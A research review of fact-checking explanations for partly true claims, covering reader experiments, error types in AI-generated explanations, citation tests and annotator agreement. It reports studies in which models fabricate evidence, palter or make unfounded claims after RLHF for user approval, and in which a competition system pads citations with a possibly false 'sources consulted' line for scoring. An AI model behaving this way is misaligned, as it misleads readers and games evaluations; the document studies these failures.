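| Mostly false, no label | −0.39 |
| Truth sandwich | +0.16 |

Only the unlabelled "mostly false" version clearly reduced belief, and the reduction was small. The effect of the labelled "false" version narrowly missed statistical significance. Belief rose slightly with the truth sandwich, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

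Tulin and colleagues suggest that the truth sandwich failed because it makes the verdict less explicit. That is plausible, but the most effective version also had no label. It differed from the others by explaining more fully when the claim was true or false. The experiment tested only one diet claim, with about 125 people in each group, so it can't establish that the fuller explanation made the difference. A label seemed to help when the verdict was "false" and to hurt when it was "mostly false", but another experiment might not find the same pattern.

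The unlabelled "mostly false" version corrected the claim best, but its readers rated the fact-checker's intentions lower than readers of the truth sandwich did, by 0.34 points out of seven. At the end, participants could choose to read up to two more fact-checks. Among people who had seen no fact-check, 71% chose at least one. The share was 13 percentage points lower among readers of the "mostly false" version and four points lower among readers of the truth sandwich, though the four-point difference was not statistically significant.

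### What readers remember a week later

Tulin and colleagues measured belief only once, straight after reading. *Combatting rumors around the French election* (Fazio, Hong and Pillai, 2023) also tested readers a week later. The study used ten articles from CrossCheck, a project in which French newsrooms jointly checked rumours during the 2017 presidential election. Each participant rated the rumours' accuracy from 0 to 10, then read one article and rated its rumour again.

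| Participants | Before reading | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 Americans | 4.2 | 1.8 | not tested |
| 276 Americans | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 500 people in France | 4.7 | 4.0 | not tested |

Among the Americans, about two-thirds of the reduction in belief remained after a week. The effect was much smaller in France, where people knew more about the election and had a stake in it. In a further experiment with 172 people in France, which used a single article, belief fell by about one point. After reading, supporters of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen believed the rumours more than supporters of Emmanuel Macron did, even when the researchers accounted for each group's earlier beliefs.

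People remembered little of what they had read. When the Americans wrote down everything they could recall, they included 19% of an article's ideas straight after reading and 9% a week later. In the first experiment, only about two-thirds correctly remembered the article's verdict immediately after reading. Just a third remembered a second label that described the type of misinformation, such as "misleading" or "manipulated", and in France only a quarter did. Such a label may be the most useful part of the verdict on a partly true claim, because it tells the reader what is wrong with the claim.

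People who remembered more detail tended to believe the rumour less, but helping people remember more did not make them believe it less. Some of the Americans took a memory test straight after reading, which helped them remember details a week later. Their belief in the rumour still rose over the week by about the same amount as everyone else's, 0.8 points.

Fazio and colleagues left partly true rumours out of all the belief figures because it was unclear what accuracy rating would be correct for them. Two of the ten articles carried the label "Attention", which CrossCheck used for claims that were partly true but exaggerated or misleading, such as a real photo from 2014 presented as evidence of an event in 2017.

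Belief ratings are hard to interpret in any experiment on partly true claims. A lower rating is always better for a false rumour, but readers can believe a partly true claim too much or too little. A score of 5 out of 10 might come from someone who knows exactly which half of the claim is true, or from someone who has no idea.

### Doubting things that are true

A correction can also affect whether people believe other information. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) used three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. According to *Fact-check?*, these measures reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible.

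People already lean towards doubt. *Fact-check?* also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. A fact-check that adds to general suspicion could make that imbalance worse. If a claim is partly true, readers might doubt the accurate part along with the false part.

In a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Readers may have assumed that someone had checked the unlabelled headlines too. A correction may make readers trust the surrounding material more if they make that assumption, and doubt it more if they don't.

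Other experiments found no loss of belief in accurate information. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people who read a full briefing on misinformation believed false claims less than people who read none (2.80 against 3.03), while belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 in every group. The results rule out a change in belief in true claims of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Tulin and colleagues asked participants to rate an accurate claim as well as the false one, and none of the five fact-checks changed the accurate claim's rating by more than 0.1 points out of five. So the spillover that Hoes and colleagues found can happen, but corrections don't always cause it.

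There is stronger evidence that corrections work than that they do harm. Fazio and colleagues cite meta-analyses showing that corrections generally reduce false belief. They describe one kind of backfire, in which people defend a deeply held view by believing the false claim more, as "extremely rare and possibly nonexistent". Several well-known backfire results have failed to replicate, so the Hong Kong result should be treated with caution. Fact-checks can also teach people something outside a single survey session. The American Press Institute reports that in a randomised study during the 2014 US election, people who were given a series of fact-checks increased their knowledge of the relevant facts by 11 percentage points compared with a control group.

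### Are segmented explanations misleading in practice?

No published experiment seems to have given readers the same facts with and without "What's true" and "What's false" headings. The case against segmented explanations is therefore inferred from studies of other formats, which have had mixed results.

The half-truth effect suggests a problem with putting "What's true" first. Barchetti and colleagues advise people who respond to misinformation to start with what is false. But their posts didn't tell readers which statement was false until the correction, whereas a heading tells them immediately. That may weaken or even remove the effect of the order.

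A "What's true" section may also increase readers' belief in a claim. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had seen neither a true claim nor a fact-check of it gave the claim an average belief rating of 3.74, while those who read only a fact-check confirming it gave 5.90. A fact-check of a true claim should raise belief, but if an explanation confirms only the minor parts of a claim, some of that extra belief could carry over to the main point. The study with unlabelled headlines also lends some support to the earlier concern about leaving the main point out of "What's false".

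The Dutch experiment is the best evidence for dividing a claim into true and false parts. Its most effective fact-check explained when the claim held and when it didn't, and readers believed the claim less after reading it. But that fact-check was continuous prose and gave reasons for each part of the judgement, so two short lists might not work as well.

A direct test would need to keep the facts the same and vary only the layout. Researchers would also have to ask readers about the main point and the details separately, because a reader who rejected the main point and one who only noticed a wrong date could give the same overall accuracy rating.

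## How do generated explanations come to misstate their evidence?

A system that generates fact-checks usually searches for evidence, selects the passages that seem useful, decides on a verdict and then writes the explanation, often with citations. Some systems take the verdict from a professional fact-checker instead, and a chatbot may skip the search and answer from memory. A mistake at one step carries over to the next, so an explanation can mislead even if the model that wrote it stuck closely to the material it received.

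Partly true claims are easy to get wrong in this way. Some of the evidence supports the claim and some contradicts it, and losing either kind can change the verdict. In the invented post about free buses, a closed bridge was the real reason for the fall in traffic. Each step could go wrong differently:

| Step | Possible mistake | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds pages about the buses and the traffic counts, but nothing about the bridge | Leaves out the real cause |
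| Selection | Finds an article that mentions the bridge, but keeps only its sentences about buses and traffic | Leaves out the real cause, although the system had found it |
| Verdict | Rates the claim Mostly True because traffic really did fall by 30% | Has to justify a rating that is too generous |
| Writing | Adds that traffic stayed low after the bridge reopened | Contains a false sentence among true ones |
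| Citation | Links the traffic figures to a page about bus passengers | Gives readers a source that doesn't support the sentence |

### From copying sentences to writing them

Early systems avoided searching for evidence by starting from a finished fact-check. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to predict the verdict and to pick out a few sentences from a professional's article as the explanation. Learning the two tasks together improved the verdicts but made the explanations worse. The researchers suspect that the passages most useful for predicting a verdict differ from those that best explain it. If so, a model can reach the right verdict and still show readers sentences that explain it poorly.

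Copied sentences can also be accurate but miss the article's point. Russo and colleagues give an example in their 2023 work on summarising fact-checking articles. The claim was that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. Full Fact's verdict was that these deaths and possible side effects were reported after vaccination, but the vaccine had not necessarily caused them. An extractive system chose the two sentences in the article most similar to the claim. One described a free newspaper making the claim, and the other gave the official count of just over 1,470 deaths following a vaccination. Both are true, but together they seem to confirm the claim.

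A second system selected sentences in the same way and then had a language model summarize them. The summary explained that a death reported after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it, which readers need to know. But it also called the claim "technically correct". The claim was about deaths *from* vaccination, so the evidence did not show that it was correct, even technically.

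Writing new sentences also allowed errors that copying could not produce. Russo and colleagues found that their models occasionally ended an explanation with "we rate this statement as false" when the claim was true. The phrase was very common in the PolitiFact summaries used for training, and the models had learned it as a standard ending.

### True evidence about something else

A system that checks a new claim has to work from whatever it can find, and search results often include accurate statements about the wrong year, the wrong place or a different person with the same name. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such statements lead language models to a wrong answer.

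Their dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on a particular date in 2015. Each question comes with three short statements. The first gives the right answer. The second is true but answers a slightly different question, for example by giving the minimum wage for 2016. The third falsely gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015, so it points to the same wrong answer as the second. Models could also reply that they had insufficient information.

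Wang and colleagues tested six models and counted only the questions each model had already answered correctly without evidence. A wrong answer therefore showed the influence of the evidence, not a gap in the model's knowledge.

| Evidence given to the model | How often it switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True statement about something else | 29.3% |
| False statement | 75.4% |
| True statement about something else, plus the right evidence | 0.9% |
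| False statement, plus the right evidence | 21.0% |

One model, OLMo 2, raised the average to 29.3% by switching in 73% of cases. The other five models switched in 16% to 26%. The switching rate also seemed to depend on the type of mismatch. Models switched in 74% of cases when the true statement was about a different thing with the same name, but in only 8% for one group of questions about locations.

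The models erred partly because they didn't always notice the mismatch. When asked separately whether a true statement applied to the question, they correctly said no only 62% of the time. Recognising the mismatch helped, but models still chose the wrong answer in 20% of the cases where they had judged the statement inapplicable.

The Welsh unemployment claim involves a similar mismatch. A model that finds only the official rate has true evidence, but about a slightly different group from the one in the claim. According to the MisleadQA results, the best protection is to find evidence that applies to the claim, since adding it almost eliminated the errors caused by true statements.

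When models received both a false statement and the right evidence, they chose the wrong answer in 38% of cases if the false statement came first, compared with 4% if the right evidence did. A search system that ranks a false page first could therefore mislead a model that also receives the correction further down.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only applicable evidence and to decline to answer if they had none. When the models had only the inapplicable true statement, wrong answers fell from 29% to 15%, but the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 12% to 78%. Even when the models had only the right evidence, their accuracy dropped from 99% to 91%.

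These six models are fairly small, and Wang and colleagues did not test larger ones or let any model reason before answering, so the rates may be much lower for the best current models. But the test was easier than real fact-checking because each statement gave its date, place or subject explicitly, which web pages often don't, and because the right answers were already in the models' memory. A model checking a new rumour has no correct answer in memory to compare with the evidence.

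### Evidence that points both ways

Evidence can conflict even when all of it is relevant. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) used an early version of the AmbiFC dataset to study how common this is. They turned yes-or-no questions from a search engine into almost 11,000 claims. Annotators marked which sections and sentences of a Wikipedia article supported or refuted each claim.

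For 15% of the claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it, often because the claim left out a place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK but false in the US. A system that retrieves only the British section will label the claim true, and its explanation will accurately reflect that section.

Supporting and refuting sentences also appeared together within single sections, in 23% of those that refuted a claim overall and 11% of those that supported one. In one section that refuted the claim overall, two sentences would each give a different verdict if read alone. Selecting single sentences is therefore riskier than selecting whole sections, which keep a statement together with its qualification.

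Finding the right sentences was difficult for the models of the time. One model scored 75 out of 100 at this task on an older dataset, whose claims annotators had written for research, but only 20 on the new claims and full-length articles. Today's models process long documents far better, so that score is only of historical interest. But even a better model can't assess a passage that the system discarded earlier.

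### Choosing passages that resemble the claim

A system entered in CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks in automated fact-checking, shows how this can happen. One of the 2026 tasks was to write a full fact-checking article from a claim, a professional fact-checker's verdict and the sources that the fact-checker had cited. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes the system, which came third out of nine.

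In a sample of 200 claims, half had six sources or fewer, but one had 94. The longest source had over 148,000 words. The system first discards any source that is shorter than the claim or not similar enough to it. It measures similarity by using a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating how close the two lists are. This model reads only the first 256 tokens of a source. The system could therefore discard a long report because it opens on a different subject, even if a later page contains the decisive fact.

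The system then groups the remaining sources by topic and selects up to ten sentences from each group. It takes each source's most similar sentence to the claim, then fills the other places with the next most similar ones. This keeps it from leaving out a source, but the sentence closest to the claim isn't necessarily the source's most important one.

Russo and colleagues had noted that their own method has the same weakness, because the sentences most similar to a claim may simply rephrase it. In the bus example, "The town made its buses free and car traffic fell" would score very well. "Repairs had closed the main bridge that summer" mentions neither buses nor traffic and would probably score badly, even though it shows why the claim is wrong. This is a particular problem for partly true claims that mislead by omission, because the missing context is often about something the claim never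 mentions.

### Fixing the verdict before writing

Truong and Tian gave the selected sentences and the professional's rating to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. They included the rating so that the model would write towards a known conclusion, a method they call "verdict anchoring".

The prompt with the rating produced better citations than a plain prompt. Citation precision, which measures how accurately the article cites its sources, rose from 0.05 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recall, which measures how comprehensively it cites them, rose from 0.14 to 0.30. Truong and Tian suggest that a model can handle citations better when it doesn't also have to work out the conclusion, but they did not test this.

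The content of the articles changed much less. A measure of how well the generated article supports the statements in the professional's article rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. The model evidently had the right verdict but not the professional's reasons for it. Those reasons matter most for partly true claims, because a rating such as Half True indicates roughly how true the claim is but not which part is false or why.

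In the competition, professionals always supplied the verdict. A fully automatic system has to produce its own, and Truong and Tian did not test what happens when the verdict is wrong. The most likely result is an explanation that presents the facts to suit the verdict. If the bus claim comes with the rating Mostly True, a model can satisfy both the rating and the evidence, without stating anything false, by opening with the 30% fall and mentioning the bridge late and briefly. In the JANUS experiments, models shifted wording and order in similar ways when they had a goal to promote. A stronger model might instead point out that the evidence doesn't match the rating, if its instructions allow it.

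Wrong verdicts were common among the models tested in 2025. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models Chinese claims to check from memory. The best model, GPT-4o, correctly judged 86% of the claims from before its training data ended and 76% of the later ones. These error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems, because better models have replaced all of those tested and a model that can search the web has an advantage with recent claims.

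Guo and colleagues also had people compare 22,000 explanations from 11 of the models with professional evidence. The annotators found flaws in 4,891 (22%). Of these, 91% came with a wrong verdict. This is expected, because an explanation for a wrong verdict must contain an error, and it doesn't show that the verdict caused the flaw. The other 428 came with a correct verdict, so an evaluation that checked only verdicts would have missed them.

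### Errors in the writing

A model can misstate good evidence even when its verdict is right. *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sorts these mistakes into nine types and illustrates them with a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of jokes about a nation run by idiots. Fact-checkers found no credible evidence that he did, and web forums credited someone called Fritz Edmunds.

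Six of the error types come in pairs, because a model can get a name, an event or a description wrong either by garbling the source or by adding something that isn't there. Crediting the list to "Fritz Foxworthy" garbles a name, while crediting it to Elon Musk adds one. The other three types are faulty reasoning, conclusions that go beyond the evidence and irrelevant evidence. For example, the evidence doesn't support the statement that Edmunds spread the rumour and blamed Foxworthy. The statement that Foxworthy is famous for his "You might be a redneck" jokes is true but irrelevant. In an explanation of a partly true claim, a sentence like that can look like support for the claim.

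Kim and colleagues asked people to look for these errors in 20 explanations by GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Only four had none. When the researchers told the model to reason step by step first, only one of 20 explanations had none, and the number of errors rose from 25 to 42. The types of error are more useful today than the percentages, because 20 explanations are far too few for a reliable rate and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

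CANDY has a much larger sample. Its annotators sorted the 4,891 flawed explanations into seven types:

| Type of error | What the model does | Number | Share | With a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Invents evidence | 1,703 | 35% | 132 |
| Factual inconsistency | Contradicts known facts | 1,340 | 27% | 71 |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | Draws a conclusion from something too broad | 716 | 15% | 58 |
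| Under-informativeness | Is too cautious or vague to help | 451 | 9% | 27 |
| Context inconsistency | Misreads or contradicts the claim | 362 | 7% | 68 |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradicts itself | 314 | 6% | 72 |
| Instruction inconsistency | Does not do what the user asked | 5 | 0.1% | 0 |

The most common error is fabrication, which can be very convincing. In response to a claim that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, one model wrote that this was not a rumour and cited a police report and confirmation by the local government. The police had investigated and found that no such case had occurred. Fabrication also made up over 40% of the flawed explanations that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ, wrote about recent claims.

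The way a claim is worded may encourage fabrication. Guo and colleagues took claims that had caused errors and rephrased them as questions, and fabrication by GPT-4o fell to 14%. They conclude that models tend to go along with a confident statement, and that a question leaves them more room to examine the claim or admit ignorance.

Overgeneralised reasoning is harder to spot because the facts in it can all be true. One claim in CANDY was that a new technology could make batteries last ten times as long. The model labelled the claim true, and the only reason in its explanation was that the technology sector had advanced rapidly in recent years. That reason is accurate and easy to confirm, but it would be just as true if the new battery did not work at all. A reader who checks only the supporting facts will miss the mistake, which is in the step from those facts to the conclusion.

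Misread claims were a smaller group, but they are especially relevant to partly true claims. When a claim is true only under a certain condition, a model that misses the condition ends up explaining a different claim. More than 60% of the 362 cases involved a missed qualifier or negation. For example, one model rejected as misinformation the true statement that antibiotics can be used to treat Covid-19 patients who also have a bacterial infection, apparently because it ignored the part about bacterial infection. Many models misread the statement that there is "no conclusive evidence" that smartphones cause brain cancer as saying that they do.

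### Testing whether citations match

Citations should make errors easier to catch, but only if each one leads to a source that supports the sentence. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, developed a test for this called citation masking and recovery. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a claim, its verdict and a set of numbered evidence passages. It writes an explanation that cites the passages by number.
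2. The researchers choose one passage and delete its number everywhere in the explanation.
3. An annotator reads the passage and the full explanation, and marks every sentence that should cite the passage. There may be one, several or none.
4. The researchers compare the marked sentences with those that originally cited the passage.

If the citations were accurate, the annotator should be able to put them back. Suppose only the second sentence of an explanation cited the chosen passage, and the annotator marks the second and the fifth. Half of the marked sentences are right, so precision is 0.5. The annotator found every original citation, so recall is 1. The final score, called F1, combines the two:

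F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67

Xing and colleagues used 100 claims and three models. In one condition, people had chosen the evidence passages. In the other, the model chose them from a longer list. These are the average F1 scores with human annotators:

| Model that wrote the explanation | Evidence chosen by people | Evidence chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
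| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The annotators had time to test only one passage for each explanation. Their results in the table suggest that models can choose their own evidence without harming the citations. The result reversed when GPT-4 did the annotation and tested every passage. It scored its own explanations at 0.67 with evidence chosen by people and 0.60 with evidence it had chosen itself.

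The difference was larger for whole explanations. Xing and colleagues counted an explanation as fully attributed if its F1 was at least 0.6. With GPT-4 as annotator, 31% of GPT-4's explanations passed when people had chosen the evidence, but only 9% when GPT-4 had. With GPT-3.5 as annotator, the figures were 66% and 35%. The rate depends heavily on the annotator, but all six annotator models gave better results when people had chosen the evidence.

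The selected passages may explain why generated explanations misstate their evidence. GPT-4 chose about five passages for each claim, while people chose about three. Its selection included 75% of the passages people chose, but 60% of the passages in it were ones people had not chosen. The prompt also required the models to use every passage they received, so they had to fit in the weaker ones.

A low score doesn't always mean that a citation is wrong. If two passages make the same point, an annotator may mark a sentence that correctly cites the other one, and the test counts this as an error. A high score doesn't mean that the explanation is true, because, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, the test doesn't check this. The test also wouldn't detect that the writer had left out an important fact.

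The GPT-4 version in these tests dates from June 2023, so the 31% can't be applied to the best models of late 2026. More recently, the organisers of the CheckThat! competition had GPT-5-mini, a small model, write articles from the claim, the verdict and shortened versions of the sources. It scored 0.22 for citation precision and 0.24 for recall. Truong and Tian's system scored only slightly higher, at 0.24 and 0.28. These scores can't be compared with those of Xing and colleagues, which come from a different test. Some of the lost points may be due to formatting, because the scoring program ignores citations that aren't in exactly the required form.

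Citations that don't help readers can also raise competition scores. After Llama writes an article, Truong and Tian's program repairs badly formatted citations. If the article mentions a source without citing it, the program adds the citation by itself at the end. It then adds a sentence listing the sources it discarded earlier and stating that they were consulted but could not be accessed. That sentence can be false, because the program also discards some sources it could read but that did not seem similar enough to the claim.

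Partly for this reason, the system scored 0.90 for covering the available evidence, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5-mini. Truong and Tian acknowledge that these additions are there for the scoring and that their program never checks whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. A reader who sees the long list of sources cannot know this and may think the article is better researched than it is.

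### When training rewards approval

Many of these errors look like accidents of searching or summarising, but training can also make models more likely to mislead. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to give answers that people are likely to rate highly. If raters can't tell whether an answer is accurate, RLHF may reward it for merely sounding good.

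*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In the main test, the models advised customers in a simulated shop who could see a product's price but not its features. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judged the replies.

After the training, more than 80% of the replies got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. But paltering, or misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%, the most of the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured. Claims without evidence rose by 55.6%. These increases appear to be in percentage points. Paltering rose much less in a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant (7.9%) and in a test with political questions (4.1%). The shop setting created an unusually strong incentive to sound positive, so the smaller figures are probably closer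 to what would happen in fact-checking.

The models also made more unfounded claims. When Llama 3 had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 21% of cases before the training and 85% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 12% to 68%. The model's own probability estimates suggested that it had not become much worse at identifying what was true, but its answers depended less on those estimates.

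Paltering was also more harmful after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of what customers chose. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 points, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed just over 0.5.

Prompts to reason step by step before answering consistently increased paltering in the models that Liang and colleagues tested, by 11.5% in GPT-4o mini. The same kind of prompt also led to more errors in the small experiment by Kim and colleagues. But in the JANUS results from 2026, reasoning did not reliably make models better or worse at neutral summaries. The older finding may not apply to current reasoning models, which learn to reason during training and don't depend on an instruction in the prompt.

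The user's apparent politics also mattered. When Liang and colleagues added a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions, paltering by Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0% to 19%. Someone who shows which answer they want when asking a chatbot to check a claim could get a similarly slanted reply.

The exact rates are uncertain because people often disagree about what counts as paltering. When at least 80% of the human raters agreed, o3-mini always agreed with them, but it matched the majority less often in less clear cases. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since changed both their models and their training. The underlying incentive is likely to outlast these rates, because people usually ask for a fact-check when they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice when a satisfying explanation has left something out.

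## How do annotators judge explanations of partly true claims?

To find misleading explanations, researchers ask annotators to rank explanations, rate them or try to work out the verdict from them. These annotators often disagree, as Liang and colleagues' raters did about paltering. The usual rating scale for misleading explanations mostly avoids this problem, because annotators judge only whether an explanation fits the right verdict.

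### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 explanations. Each marks 20 as misleading, but only eight are the same.

| | B: misleading | B: not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| A: not misleading | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They gave the same answer for 8 + 68 = 76 explanations, and 76% sounds respectable. But two people who each picked 20 explanations at random would also agree most of the time. Both would pick a given explanation with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would pass over it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance alone gives 68% agreement. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

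kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The kappa here is low, at 0.25, because the annotators agreed on only eight of the 32 explanations that at least one of them marked as misleading. Depending on how disagreements are settled, a researcher could report that 8%, 20% or 32% of the explanations were misleading.

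The measure has several versions. Fleiss' kappa allows for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for rankings. Free-marginal kappa assumes that an annotator answering at random would choose every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is then 50%, and the same 100 pairs of answers score (0.76 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.52. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same formula.

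### Ranking explanations

For *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, three annotators each ranked 40 sets of explanations of political claims. Each set contained PolitiFact's summary, an explanation from a model that only picks sentences from the full article, and one from a model that also predicts the verdict. The annotators did not know which text was which and could give tied ranks.

They ranked the texts on four criteria. Coverage meant including every important point. Non-redundancy meant having nothing repeated or irrelevant, and non-contradiction meant having nothing that contradicted the claim and the fact-check. The fourth criterion was overall quality. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

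| Criterion | PolitiFact's summary | Model that picks sentences | Model that also predicts the verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
| Overall | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they rely on a result, and none of these values is close to that. The annotators agreed less on non-contradiction than they would have by chance.

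The human-written text ranked best on every criterion except non-contradiction, where one annotator's rankings kept it from first place. That annotator gave it an average rank of 2.18, by far the worst of the three texts. The other two annotators ranked it best, with averages of 1.13 and 1.03.

The wording of the criterion may explain these rankings. A good explanation of a false claim has to contradict it, and a good explanation of a half-true claim has to confirm part of it and contradict the rest. For example, PolitiFact gave a Half True rating to a claim in the dataset that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. Its summary confirms that the country's largest blowout was in 1969, then points out that two more of the world's largest followed in 1970 and that much smaller spills have been devastating. An annotator who took the instruction literally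 could mark this summary down for contradicting part of the claim, even though a good fact-check has to do so, and might prefer a vaguer text that didn't clearly contradict it. This is only one possible reading of one person's rankings, and testing it would require separate results for true, false and half-true claims.

Atanasova and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to small differences in rank and partly to annotators' different habits with ties. These habits can differ widely. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2021) tested a program that cuts, reorders and paraphrases sentences copied from a fact-checking article. Two annotators compared 40 explanations of political claims before and after editing. When asked which version had less repetition and irrelevant material, one annotator chose the edited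 version 87.5% of the time, while the other called it a tie 82.5% of the time. On fluency, the first annotator preferred the edited version 57.5% of the time, while the second preferred the original 77.5% of the time.

A high fluency rating is also weak evidence of accuracy. One health and science fact-check dealt with a rumour that armed Muslim men had fired on hikers in California. The original text stated that there was no evidence of a crime by the men police had detained. The edited text stated that there was no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", whom nobody had accused. In that dataset, both annotators preferred the edited explanations for fluency more often than the originals.

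### Working out the verdict

Another design comes closer to testing the overall impression an explanation leaves. Annotators read the claim and the explanation without the verdict, then decide whether the claim is true. If the explanation works, they should reach the same verdict as the fact-checker.

Atanasova and colleagues gave each explanation to two annotators, who had to choose between true and false or report that they had too little information:

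| Result | PolitiFact's summary | Model that picks sentences | Model that also predicts the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the right verdict | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Both chose the wrong verdict | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Both had too little information | 7% | 25% | 19% |
| They disagreed | 47% | 40% | 43% |

The human-written summaries led both annotators to the right verdict most often, but they also caused the most disagreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.27 for these summaries, compared with 0.40 for the weakest explanations. Agreement on the weakest explanations was higher partly because the annotators agreed that they gave too little information, so high agreement can mean that explanations are uniformly bad.

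When annotators used PolitiFact's full six-point scale, they disagreed about 68% of the human-written summaries, and both annotators chose the right rating for only 21%. The professional explanations often conveyed roughly whether a claim was true but not how true it was, which is what matters for a partly true claim.

Two features of the test probably made PolitiFact's summaries look worse than they are. Annotators had to choose between true and false, and neither is correct for a claim that is half true, so two annotators who understood the explanation equally well could still answer differently. The dataset's creators had also removed every sentence containing words that gave away the rating, and may have removed some of the reasons with them. For example, one claim rated Half True said that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. PolitiFact's summary,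 as it appears in the dataset, only asks how accurate the speaker was and repeats the claim. One of the models did better on this claim because it included the number of cancelled modifications, 699,924, which is slightly more than half.

Jolly and colleagues ran a similar test in which two annotators read 30 explanations of each type. These are the results for political claims:

| Annotator and version | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Too little information |
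|---|---|---|---|
| First, copied sentences | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| First, edited | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Second, copied sentences | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Second, edited | 13 | 10 | 7 |

Both annotators found at least 16% of the explanations insufficient to reach a verdict, and the first annotator found 30% insufficient with edited text. Jolly and colleagues report an 80% success rate for that annotator with copied sentences, but they exclude the insufficient explanations. The rate is 67% when all 30 explanations are counted. The 80% figure is too generous because an explanation that leaves readers unable to decide has also failed.

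The annotators could not label a claim partly true, so some may have chosen "insufficient" even when an explanation had correctly persuaded them that the claim was partly true.

The results for health claims are more worrying. A separate pair of annotators never reported having too little information, but their verdicts were wrong for between nine and 18 of the 30 explanations. The samples are too small for the exact rates to mean much, but the pattern suggests that people can't be relied on to say whether an explanation is clear enough.

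### Rules for claims that are true but misleading

Some of this disagreement comes from the labels. If annotators have no rule for a claim that is accurate but misleading, each has to invent one. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) wrote detailed rules for *AVERITEC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Besides "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", annotators could choose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

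The fourth label covers claims that mislead without being clearly false. The guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only run unopposed. The label also applies when a claim ignores a recent change, such as a politician's new position on subsidies, and when sources conflict. Explanations in this rather mixed category have to supply what a claim leaves out or, when sources conflict, report the disagreement and perhaps leave it open.

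Claims with several parts have their own rules:

- Annotators split a claim into separate claims if its parts can stand alone.
- If a claim states that one thing caused another, they label the causal link and ignore whether each event happened.
- If they can refute one part and lack evidence about the other, the whole claim is refuted.
- If evidence supports one part and is missing for the other, the label is "not enough evidence".

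Under the rule about causes, the invented post about free buses would be labelled refuted, even though traffic did fall. The rules don't cover a claim that can't be split but has one supported part and one refuted part, although that is the most obvious kind of partly true claim. Splitting handles many partly true claims by turning each into a true claim and a false one. This makes labelling easier, but the explanation no longer has to convey how much each part matters, which is its hardest job.

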